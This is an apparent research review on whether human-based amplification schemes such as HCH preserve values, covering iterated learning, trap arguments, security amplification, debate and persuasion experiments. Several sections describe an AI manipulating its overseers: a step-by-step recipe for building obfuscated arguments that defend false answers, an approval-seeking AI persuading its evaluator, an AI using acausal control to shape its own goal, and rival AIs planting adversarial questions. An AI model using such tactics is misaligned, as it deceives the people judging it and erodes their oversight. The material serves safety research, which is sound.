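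*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) concludes that a chain of this kind can't preserve what it started with beyond the time it takes to settle, unless its procedure changes over time. For example, each copy could pass on slightly more evidence than the one before. If the first copy's notes contain 20 independent considerations of the kind described above, and each later copy's notes contain one more than the last, then the chance that the chain ever abandons "equal" is below 9%, even over infinitely many handovers. But the notes would have to grow without limit, and the same rule would preserve a mistake just as well.

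Keeping the reasons in the notes is more practical, and it also protected learning in the model of gradual drift. The theorem assumes that each learner sees only new data, so it doesn't cover copies who pass on the argument about the baby word for word. If that argument multiplies the odds of "equal" by 100, every copy who reads only that argument will hold "equal" with probability 10/(10 + 0.9), or 92%.

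New evidence from outside the chain also changes where it settles. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, analysed chains in which each learner hears the previous learner's words and also sees a sample of the things those words describe. If the samples are representative, and learners treat what they see as evidence about which hypothesis is right, the chain settles close to the belief that a single learner would reach, on average, from one such sample, instead of converging to the prior.

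If each copy of Hugh spends the morning reading about the biology of hens, the chain should therefore settle near what Hugh would think after one morning's reading. This is better than his uninformed opinion, and the effect of errors in the notes would still fade along the chain. But the evidence doesn't build up from day to day. For a chain to draw on more than one person can learn in a day, the copies must pass evidence on in their notes. The notes then have more influence on each copy, so the risks described for attractors return.

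### When copies choose their best guess

The proof assumes that learners adopt views in proportion to their probability. A careful person might instead adopt whichever view now seems more likely. Griffiths and Kalish found that this small change greatly affects where the chain settles.

In the hen example, a copy who reads one consideration for "equal" still thinks "less" is 69% likely. If every copy writes down his best guess, they all choose "less" from the first handover on, and "equal", to which Hugh gave a 10% chance, disappears for good. With a weaker prior, a single consideration is enough to change a copy's mind. The table shows how often such chains hold the favoured view in the long run, when an informative consideration favours the writer's view 80% of the time.

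| Hugh's prior for the favoured view | Copies adopt views in proportion to probability | Copies adopt the likelier view | Copies adopt the likelier view, and half the considerations are neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 86% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

When copies choose the likelier view, the strength of Hugh's leaning has no effect until it is strong enough to outweigh a consideration on the other side. With no neutral considerations, a 70% leaning vanishes. If half of the considerations are neutral, a copy who reads a neutral one chooses the favoured view, and even a 51% leaning settles at 86%.

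Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) showed in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases in this way. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a feature found in nearly every language may come from a very slight preference in the people who learn languages, so its prevalence is weak evidence of how strong the preference is. Similarly, a moral conclusion that every long chain of Hughs reached might express a deep conviction, or a slight preference that thousands of copies fell back on when the notes gave them no reason to choose otherwise.

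A chain that passed on probabilities instead of verdicts would avoid the problem. A copy of Hugh who is 69% confident of "less" would then write a note that reflects his doubt. Griffiths and Kalish note that their result for the data also holds if learners never settle on one hypothesis and instead produce new data by averaging over all of them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The proof also requires each learner to know how the previous one produced the data. Copies of Hugh may find it hard to meet this condition, because they have to judge how much a predecessor's opinion is worth. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues) gives the example of a jury of twelve. The jurors pass round a notepad to record a preliminary vote, and the paper is so thin that each can read the previous juror's vote. Every juror has seen the same trial and thinks there is a 60% chance that the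 plaintiff should win. Each treats the previous vote as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time.

According to the theorem, the jury should settle at 60%, but it settles at 67%, and in most simulated juries nearly everyone votes the same way. The jurors count the trial evidence twice, once in their own opinion and once in the vote of a neighbour who saw the same trial.

Copies of Hugh are in this position. A copy who reads "my predecessor, a careful man, concluded that hens matter less" may treat this as support for his own inclination, though it is the same inclination in the same man. He can avoid the mistake if the notes separate what earlier copies found out from what they were disposed to think. That is difficult for moral questions, where a considered opinion often mixes the two.

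Copies have the advantage of sharing a prior, as the theorem requires. Mixing in other people to expose Hugh's blind spots would change where the chain settles, and the result might not be a compromise. In one of the simulations by Navarro and colleagues, 95% of learners had no initial leaning about a grammatical rule, and 5% strongly expected sentences to follow it. In the long run, nearly 80% of sentences followed the rule, because the convinced learners hardly changed their minds while the undecided ones adapted to whatever they heard. When the learners also picked the most probable hypothesis each time, almost everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth handover. A chain with one committed vegetarian for every nineteen undecided people could likewise become mostly vegetarian, even though nobody had offered a better argument.

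## Can honest reasoners be trapped by an argument?

A gloomy tone or a slight leaning can take over a chain without anybody arguing for it. An argument can also take over by convincing one copy after another. A trap argument persuades people of a conclusion they would have been right to avoid, and it tends to spread because the people it persuades pass it on.

### How a search turns up bad arguments

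An argument can trap honest reasoners even if nobody designed it to. Suppose Hugh asks a tree of copies of himself whether he should change how he treats animals. The copies examine 100,000 arguments, 100 of which are sound, and report the ones that convince them. If a copy accepts a sound argument 90% of the time and an unsound one 1% of the time, the copies will report about 90 sound arguments and 999 unsound ones. About 92% of the arguments that reach the next level are then unsound, even though every copy is honest and has good judgment.

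If the copies made independent mistakes, a second reader would accept 81 of the 90 sound arguments but only about 10 of the 999 unsound ones. But the second reader is also Hugh, so an argument that convinced him the first time because of a blind spot will probably convince him again.

A larger search also finds stranger arguments. If one argument in a million could persuade Hugh to do something terrible, he would probably never come across one in his lifetime. In a tree where a billion copies of him each consider one new argument, about a thousand would encounter one.

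### The contagion threshold

Whether an argument reaches the top depends on how often it convinces the next person up. Let q be the share of copies at one level who accept the argument. Each copy on the level above receives ten replies, and a reply that carries the argument convinces him with probability p. He accepts the argument unless all ten replies fail to convince him, so the share who accept it at his level is

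1 − (1 − pq)¹⁰.

When q is small, this is close to 10pq. If 10p is below 1, the share shrinks at every level and the argument dies out. If 10p is above 1, the share grows, then levels off once many copies hear the argument from several assistants at once.

| Chance p that one reply convinces the reader | 10p | Share of copies who accept the argument after many levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0% |
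| 0.11 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 99.9% |

The number of believers falls at every level, because each copy reports to only one person and often fails to convince him. The share of believers can still rise, because each level has a tenth as many people as the one below. At p = 0.2, convincing one reader in five is enough for an argument to spread to most of the tree.

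The tree in the earlier example has only ten levels, so an argument may not spread fully before it reaches the top. If one copy in 1,000 on the bottom level accepts it, the chance that the person at the top accepts it is about 34% when p is 0.2, and about two in a million when p is 0.05.

This model assumes that each copy who reads an argument has an independent chance of being convinced, which is doubtful for copies of one man. Some arguments would convince Hugh on almost any day, and for them p is close to 1. If each of the billion copies on the bottom level has a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of such an argument, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and the argument will then probably reach the top. The model also leaves out rebuttals, which can travel up the tree too. A copy who receives the argument together with a good reply is less likely to accept it.

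One defence is for each copy to accept an argument only if at least two of his ten replies independently convince him. At p = 0.2, every argument then dies out. At p = 0.5, an argument dies out if fewer than about 12% of the bottom copies hold it, and spreads if more do. So the rule, like voting, blocks rare arguments whether or not they are sound.

### Unfamiliar territory

Wei Dai argued that human values may be reliable only in familiar conditions, which is a reason to expect that a search like this would find arguments that work on careful people. Machine learning models have a similar problem. A model trained to spot bone tumours in one hospital's X-rays may have learned to rely on the tint of those images, and it would then fail on images from another hospital's machine. People have also met only a narrow range of situations and ideas, and a vast process of reflection would expose them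 to far more. Wei Dai concluded that researchers shouldn't assume that the human in an AI system is safe.

Christiano took the worry seriously but gave it less weight. He suggested one version of it, in which people's values withstand the kinds of change that occur in nature but are much less robust to new kinds. Wei Dai thought that well-meaning AI corrupting human values was about as great an existential risk as badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years. Christiano guessed that work on value corruption would have about a tenth of the impact of work on AI motivation.

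David Udell applied the worry to HCH in a paper he wrote as a doctoral student in philosophy. He calls a question adversarial if it changes a copy's goals so much that the copy stops answering in good faith. Such inputs exist, since the books and speeches of political ideologies have led many people to abandon their earlier goals and recruit others. Udell doesn't think they are a serious threat to HCH, because the designers can choose a person who isn't susceptible and have him work in a careful frame of mind.

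Udell worried more about threats. Suppose a copy uses a theorem-proving program to check his models of the world for bad consequences. The program returns a valid proof that someone will simulate him many times and torture every simulation unless he acts in a certain way. He checks the proof and finds no mistake. He might then give in, against the goals he started the day with. Udell notes that nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this kind, but if even one exists, a large enough search could find it.

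His remedies include a rulebook that forbids copies from running open-ended computer searches, and extra copies who read the others' transcripts and remove any copy that has gone wrong. He reports Christiano's intuition that safeguards should stay ahead of the dangers as the tree grows, because the copies would use the tree's computing power efficiently on safeguards but would come across dangerous questions only by accident.

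The rulebook might also tell copies to decline political questions. A commenter replied that moral progress seems inescapably political, so HCH couldn't help with it. Udell accepted this because he thinks people reason hopelessly badly about politics, and he hoped a later, better AI system could help. That is reasonable if HCH is a research assistant, but the rule would not serve HCH's purpose if HCH is meant to define Hugh's enlightened judgment, because copies would decline questions such as how much weight to give a hen's suffering.

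### Distrusting arguments you can't refute

Copies could instead answer moral questions but not treat their failure to refute an argument as enough reason to act on it. This is good advice because, in the example of the 100,000 arguments, a copy who finds a reported argument convincing should still think there is only about an 8% chance that it is sound. The argument reached him because somebody like him couldn't find a flaw, so his own failure to find one is weak evidence.

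Copies who distrusted every surprising argument would reject good ones too. In the five-day chain, the third copy changed his mind when he noticed that he gave a baby's suffering full weight. If he had distrusted every surprising argument, he would have left the figure at 1/10. A copy could use a surprising argument to choose what the next copies investigate, but not to settle the answer. But the last copy has to answer, and he is no better at spotting a flaw in the argument than the first.

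When Christiano introduced HCH, he noted this trade-off between keeping the human guarded and making the system capable, and he didn't claim to know whether a prudent person could avoid it.

### Security amplification

In October 2016, Christiano proposed security amplification, a way to make a group of copies harder to mislead than any one of them. It deals with inputs that make a copy fail nearly every time, while reliability amplification, the voting scheme, deals with random failures. He measures security by how hard it is to find such an input, and aims to increase that difficulty at each round of amplification.

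His suggested method, meta-execution, avoids showing any copy the whole input. Suppose Hugh behaves terribly whenever he sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a copy is told only that there is a sentence with a certain list of words. For each word, there is another copy who has seen it and can answer questions about it. The copies work out the sentence's meaning by questioning each other, and perhaps none of them ever reads the three words together. To trigger the failure, an attacker has to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which is harder, especially if the copies vary their wording at random.

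Persuasive arguments are harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to judge them. Christiano hoped that copies could judge them more abstractly. A copy would decide on a procedure for checking whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b, rather than read the argument and notice whether it feels right. Other copies would carry out the procedure, and Hugh could then read a description of it and ask whether it should have convinced him.

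The scheme would fail if an argument convinced Hugh, the evaluation of that argument also convinced him when he examined it, and so on at every further level. No amount of security amplification would remove such an argument. Christiano had trouble constructing a plausible example that was plainly wrong, and he wasn't sure that such an argument should be called unreasonable. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists who say that it opened their eyes, which may be an example. Splitting the novel among thousands of copies of a reader, each of whom reads one sentence, would probably destroy its effect, but it would also destroy the effect of a great novel that taught its readers something true.

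Meta-execution depends on small messages. According to Udell, Christiano estimated that a message is guaranteed to be safe only up to about six common English words. It is hard to see how so few ordinary words could convert a thoughtful person, as a manifesto plausibly could. A limit of 280 characters, the length of a tweet, is much riskier because it allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages.

However, a limit on each message doesn't limit the conversation. A critic of Udell's paper pointed out that the first short message can work without converting anybody, as long as it prompts the reader to ask a question whose answer continues the process. The contest entrant eric_langlois, who showed that copies with pointers could run any program, had argued that the limit can also move the problem from the copies to the system as a whole. Christiano listed this objection among the winners in *Prize for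 probable problems* and awarded eric_langlois $3,000. He later added a note to his original proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but meta-execution could not work on its own.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Small steps also don't protect against a flaw somewhere in a very long argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge has no way to confirm this.

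They call these obfuscated arguments and give a simplified example from cryptography. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048, an enormous number, is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. He picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which unless she can factor the number. She can prove her own answer using a standard test for primes, but he can reply that her proof must also contain a mistake that he can't locate.

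In this case, a judge could probably learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for making them:

1. Take the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
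3. Argue that this claim is true and supports your answer.
4. Repeat the process many times.

If the answer is wrong, ten such claims have only about one chance in 1,000 of all being true. The debater will probably have several false claims to reason from, so he can easily defend a false answer without knowing which claims are false.

Random checks help little if a single wrong step is enough to ruin the argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 100 steps at random finds it 10% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore think we can trust only arguments that are short enough to check or whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. If it would take 100 wrong steps out of 1,000 to overturn the conclusion, 100 random checks would almost certainly find at least one.

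They expect the problem to limit iterated amplification as well as debate. In a tree of honest Hughs, nobody would follow the recipe on purpose, but a copy could produce the same kind of argument by accident. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. A case for a moral conclusion might rest on hundreds of small judgments that each look reasonable to Hugh, and he could check dozens of them without finding the one he would reject.

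### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed rules under which the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits the case for it into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim. Alice then picks a claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns points only if she is right, and the number of points depends on how far off he was. The process repeats until a claim is small enough for a human to judge directly.

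Suppose Alice uses the trick with the prime factors and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, claiming that each range contains no prime factor. If neither debater knows which claim is false, Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks, Bob's estimate is nearly right, so she gains almost nothing and can no longer win with a flaw that neither of them can find.

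The main theorem has two parts:

- Completeness. An honest Alice can earn a positive expected payoff against any Bob, if she can answer every claim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable.
- Soundness. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep her average payoff low when her answers are wrong, using only a limited multiple of her computing power. This part doesn't require stability.

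Stability means that small errors in the claims can't have large effects on the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. The majority verdict has ρ = 4, since a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument that needs ten claims to all be true has ρ = 10.

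The difference is large in a deep argument. The payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With nine levels, it is about one in a million for ρ = 4 and one in ten billion for ρ = 10. A smaller payoff makes honest play harder to distinguish from dishonest play, and the computation Bob needs to tell them apart grows with the inverse square of the payoff. The bound on his computation also includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of claims at each split. For the ten-way splits in Hugh's tree, that factor is about a billion, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few claims at a time.

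The protocol protects against traps by rejecting conclusions that have only unstable arguments in their favour, even if those conclusions are true. The original preprint had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the researchers found the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction. One reader praised the formal work but thought that the title oversold it, and that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments threaten schemes that divide up problems.

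For value drift, the theorem's most important assumption is that the human, Hugh, judges the smallest claims correctly by definition. The theorem therefore protects against an argument whose flaw is hard to find, but not against a small moral claim that Hugh wrongly accepts. This gap matters because a bad moral argument often gets its persuasive power from a single premise.

### How persuasive can text be?

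The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Across four experiments, persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

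The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion against a control group that chatted about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift towards the proposal, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
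|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no individual persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

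The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

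This partly supports using small messages as a defence in HCH, but the limited AI was still about as persuasive as coached champion debaters. The accuracy result is worrying even for a tree with no adversary, because a copy who reads ten replies full of claims is in a position much like the participants'.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. A tree of copies may not benefit from this fading, because each copy reports at the end of the day he hears the argument and the copy above him uses the report immediately.

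The experiments are only indirect evidence about trap arguments. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies with strangers, and they may have been less careful than someone chosen for HCH. People can also change their opinion about a policy without changing their values or making a mistake. The persuaders were trying to change participants' minds, whereas copies of Hugh are supposed to be trying to help him.

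### Influence from outside

An AI rewarded when Hugh approves of its work has an incentive to persuade him. This is a direct problem for max-HCHᴬ, in which an algorithm seeks the best evaluation from a human who has help. The human reads what the algorithm produces, so the algorithm can look for text that wins approval whether or not the text deserves it. Christiano hoped that his evaluators would be secure enough to withstand this search, which is why he thought security amplification mattered.

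An AI might influence the reflection even if it can't send Hugh a message. Christiano's 2012 proposal gives an AI the goal U, which the simulated Hugh settles on after centuries of thought. A critic worried that the AI would use what he called acausal control to make Hugh choose a U that is easy to maximize. Acausal control means influencing someone's decision through their predictions of you, without any signal passing between you. Suppose Hugh tries to predict what the AI would do under each definition of U he is considering. If he expects it to cause a disaster under one of them, he will choose another. An AI that can work this out has a reason to become the kind that would cause disasters under definitions it finds inconvenient. The critic thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

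Another participant answered that the AI has no control over a program that doesn't listen to it. The simulated person should take no input from the AI and should not run a copy of it, or of any other dangerous AI. This reverses the usual confinement problem, because the person has to keep the AI out.

Christiano replied that once the simulated people are powerful enough, they *will* let the AI in, or will define U in a way that refers to it, because that is how they control it. The others took him to mean that the simulated people might eventually study the AI, or partly simulate it, once they knew enough theory to do so safely. On this view, isolation is a precaution that the people inside may decide to drop. An argument for dropping it is therefore one of the most dangerous that a long deliberation could find, since a mistake at that point would let the AI influence everything that follows.

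The question given to HCH can also be an attack. A commenter on Udell's paper described a rival AI that searches for an innocent-looking message which, as the tree works through it, leads some copy to write an adversarial question for the others. This could happen even if the copies followed the rulebook perfectly and ran no dangerous searches themselves, because the attacker has already done the searching. Udell replied that he had assumed no such attackers could reach HCH yet. Imitating Hugh with a trained model would give outsiders another way to attack.

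Christiano thought that a careful person could largely protect their values from such pressures by separating their reflection from the events that drive competition. In the extreme case, someone would think in isolation on their own schedule and take control of their resources only when ready. Wei Dai had given him reasons why this would not be fully satisfactory even if it worked as intended, but Christiano didn't think these reasons were likely enough to matter for the problem to be a top priority. Isolation would keep out a rival's messages, but the person could still think of a trap argument alone.

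## What have experiments with people shown?

Nobody can run an experiment on a tree of a billion people, but psychologists have been passing stories, drawings and opinions along chains of people for almost a century. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues for doing such experiments with AI in mind, because any scheme built on human judgment depends on how people reason. Researchers can study this now by having people play the parts that machines would take later.

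### Stories and a moving light

In a transmission chain, each participant passes material to the next, as in the game of telephone. *Iterated Learning* traces the method to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who called it serial reproduction in 1932. He showed someone a story or a picture, asked them to reproduce it from memory, and gave the result to the next person. In his best-known example, British readers tended to shorten a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and make its strange details more familiar. Bartlett concluded that material drifts towards what people already expect. His evidence was weak because changes to a story are hard to measure and he had not said beforehand what his participants' biases were.

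Jacobs and Campbell measured the effect in 1961 with a visual illusion. In a dark room, a still point of light seems to move, and people with nothing to compare it with rely on each other's estimates of how far. People left to themselves said about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell filled small groups with confederates who said 15 or 16 inches, then replaced the members one at a time until only genuine participants remained. The newcomers went along with the exaggeration at first, and it persisted for several generations after the last confederate left. But it faded quickly in every version of the experiment, and adding confederates made little difference. Each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the people who had taught them.

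In a follow-up, *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif argued that the false norm had faded because it was too far-fetched. They put three confederates in a group with one high-school student, and each person called out 30 estimates per generation. The confederates' estimates centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. Groups without confederates averaged about 4.75 inches. After the confederates had gone, the experiment ran for eight more generations, with one of the four members replaced each time.

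| Generations without confederates | 12-inch norm: group's average | 12-inch norm: newcomer's estimates within the false range | 18-inch norm: group's average | 18-inch norm: newcomer's estimates within the false range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 93% | 15.9 | 55% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 70% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 | 29% | 7.0 | 0% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 25% | 6.5 | 0% |

By the fourth generation, the groups that had started with the larger exaggeration (18 inches rather than 12) were giving the smaller estimates. In the model of gradual drift, a newcomer preserved about 88% of the group's departure from 4.75 inches in the 12-inch groups and about 77% in the 18-inch groups. If this carries over to deliberation, a distortion that Hugh finds plausible will last longer than one that surprises him.

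The experiment had only two groups for each norm, and the participants had no stake in how far a light moved. MacNeil and Sherif pointed out that attitudes to politics and religion can last for generations even when they no longer suit people's circumstances.

In a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, three people who could not communicate each had to name a number from 0 to 10 so that the total matched a target. The experimenters taught each team one of at least 25 workable procedures, then replaced its members one by one over 11 generations. Teams taught a complicated procedure dropped it by the fourth generation, while teams taught an easy one kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy. When several answers suit people equally well, a chain may keep whichever one it began with.

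### Learning a curve

In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish worked with a colleague to test their theorem that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to its members' prior. They arranged 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a blue bar and tried to set a red bar to the right height, with the correct height appearing after each attempt. After 50 trials, the student did 50 more without feedback, and these answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. The first student in each chain learned either a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve or a random set of pairs.

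Of the 32 chains, 28 ended on a rising straight line, usually within a few generations, whatever the first student had learned. Three settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student. This is roughly what the theorem predicts, since earlier studies had found that people learn rising lines most easily. The falling line would be a less likely hypothesis that chains sometimes visit. The experimenters said they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had reached their final distribution.

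The students didn't know that anyone would learn from their answers, and they could pass on only those answers. A student who noticed a U-shape couldn't describe it to the next student. Copies of Hugh could write such descriptions, so the experiment is better evidence about chains that pass on only verdicts than about chains that pass on reasons.

### Chains about people and groups

More recent chains have used material closer to opinion. Woźniak, Charbonneau and Knoblich (2026), in *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, put 180 people into 18 chains of ten and told each person that they belonged to one of two imaginary villages. Participants read what percentage of each village was friendly, lazy, busy and so on for 21 traits. After reading about each trait, they marked both percentages from memory on a line labelled only at its ends, and their marks became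 the figures the next person read.

The average figure fell from 50% to about 35% over the ten handovers, for good, neutral and bad traits alike. Good and neutral traits faded more slowly when they described the participant's own village, but the difference for bad traits was not statistically significant. So a meaningless label led people to pass on a slightly more flattering picture of their own village, even though they had read exact numbers.

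The figures fell by about 1.5 points per handover on average, mostly because of how people use a line. Woźniak and colleagues asked 30 other people to mark random numbers on the same line, with no villages involved, and these people also placed numbers below 50 too far to the left. The researchers had expected the figures to approach what people believe about the general population, but for most traits they fell below those beliefs, and the two sets of numbers were not significantly correlated. A chain can therefore converge to a quirk of its response format that is unrelated to its members' beliefs or values.

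Percentages that began at 50 or above tended to settle near 50, while those that began lower tended towards 0. In about 8% of handovers, participants swapped which village had the higher figure, probably because they remembered the numbers correctly but attached them to the wrong villages. Hugh's copies could make the same mistake with two moral weights, though written notes should make it rarer.

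Stories about people change in a more one-sided way. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021), material that aroused negative emotions was among the most likely to survive retelling. Information about survival was also more likely to be passed on, but positive emotional material was not. If the same is true of notes on a moral question, vivid accounts of cruelty to hens would last longer than accounts of contented hens. That might help Hugh if he has been ignoring the cruelty, but the vivid accounts would last longer whether or not they were representative.

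In these experiments, no participant passed on a moral argument. The results show that small preferences can affect what people pass on, but they don't show whether careful people who explain their reasons to each other would keep a considered moral view.

### Ten minutes each

Christiano and his critics disagreed about whether people can divide difficult thinking into short pieces. The research organisation Ought (2018) set out to test whether small pieces of work by people "who don't know the big picture" can add up to answers to difficult questions. It developed software called Mosaic for trees of questions and answers. As a side project, Ought built Relay, which let people divide the work however they liked.

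From September to November 2018, the Relay experiment had chains of volunteer programmers work on mathematical programming puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document and the code so far, then handed both to someone who had never seen the problem. In total, the 103 programmers worked for 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

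The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle. They made a lot of progress, but someone introduced a mistake in a single line of code, and it was still there when the last player finished. Finding it would have taken more than ten minutes. Errors in Relay persisted because checking the inherited work took longer and longer while each player's time stayed the same, which would also be true in a chain of Hughs whose notes get longer every day.

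One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a clear next step that a newcomer could complete without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to label their notes so others knew which parts to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

The experiment does not show that relays must fail. Most players were new to the format, many puzzles received only a few turns, and nobody carefully compared relays with people working alone. The organisers thought players might improve with practice, and concluded only that inexperienced relays are probably less efficient.

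### Judging one step of an argument

By late 2019, Ought had moved from dividing up the work of answering to dividing up the work of checking. More than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week on its experiments. The results that Ought (2020) published in January concerned reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert, and the procedure resembled a very small tree:

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."
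2. The expert wrote several smaller claims in support, and backed each one with short quotations.
3. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if the smaller claims were all true, and others how likely a smaller claim was given the quotations.
5. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

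Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level argument and the best setting, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, classifying 69% correctly. That figure is inflated because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Other settings gave 59% and 55%, and Ought called the method brittle. The experiment did not establish that two levels worked better than one.

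The settings differed in how they combined the judges' estimates. In the best one, a step failed if any judge thought it less than about 23% likely to be true. The setting with the 55% result required the median estimate to be at least 75%. Judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most false steps was above 50%. An ordinary majority vote would therefore have made things worse, as it does in any group whose members are more likely to be wrong than right.

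Some of the false arguments got through because the judges lacked context. In one review, Ebert called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. A judge who saw only those words could reasonably conclude that the activists were in high school. The evidence against this was spread over the whole review, so no short quotation contained it. Other arguments contained a logical gap, but the objecting expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. Ought proposed letting objectors explain themselves and simplifying the steps, but had not yet tried either.

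A tree of Hughs would have an advantage over these judges, since copies can answer follow-up questions. But the judges started with no opinion about the claims, and people often do have opinions on moral questions. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes three experiments in which people rated arguments on political topics. According to the article, whether they already agreed with the conclusion affected their ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the argument did. All of Hugh's copies would bring the same opinions to each step about hens, so giving each of them a smaller piece might not make them any more impartial.

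Later evidence is mixed. Barnes and Christiano's tests of debate in 2020 found arguments whose flaws neither side could locate, which is a bad sign for checking arguments part by part. The language model that solved the million-move puzzle in 2025 is a good sign for working in tiny steps, but the researchers had supplied the strategy. In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) argue that a population of people with little time and limited mental resources can build up information over generations through a form of Bayesian reasoning spread across its members.

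### Groups that talk

The people in these chains mostly worked alone. Research on group discussion has produced two apparently opposite findings.

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme version of their view after discussing it. In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues had about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even when people recorded them privately afterwards. Possible explanations are that like-minded groups produce more arguments for their own side, that people grow more confident when others agree, and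 that they shift their position to keep the group's good opinion.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information, which is close to asking for the public's enlightened judgment. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together, often for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree, and then answer the same survey again. In 2019, about 500 American voters took part in one near Dallas, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Opinions in these polls often change, but Fishkin and his colleagues have not found that the groups consistently move towards extremes.

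Groups in a deliberative poll are mixed, an organiser chooses the information to represent different sides, a moderator keeps a few people from dominating, and nobody asks the group for a verdict. The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, had only their own knowledge to draw on, and tried to reach agreement. Because all of these features differ at once, we cannot tell which ones matter by comparing the two designs.

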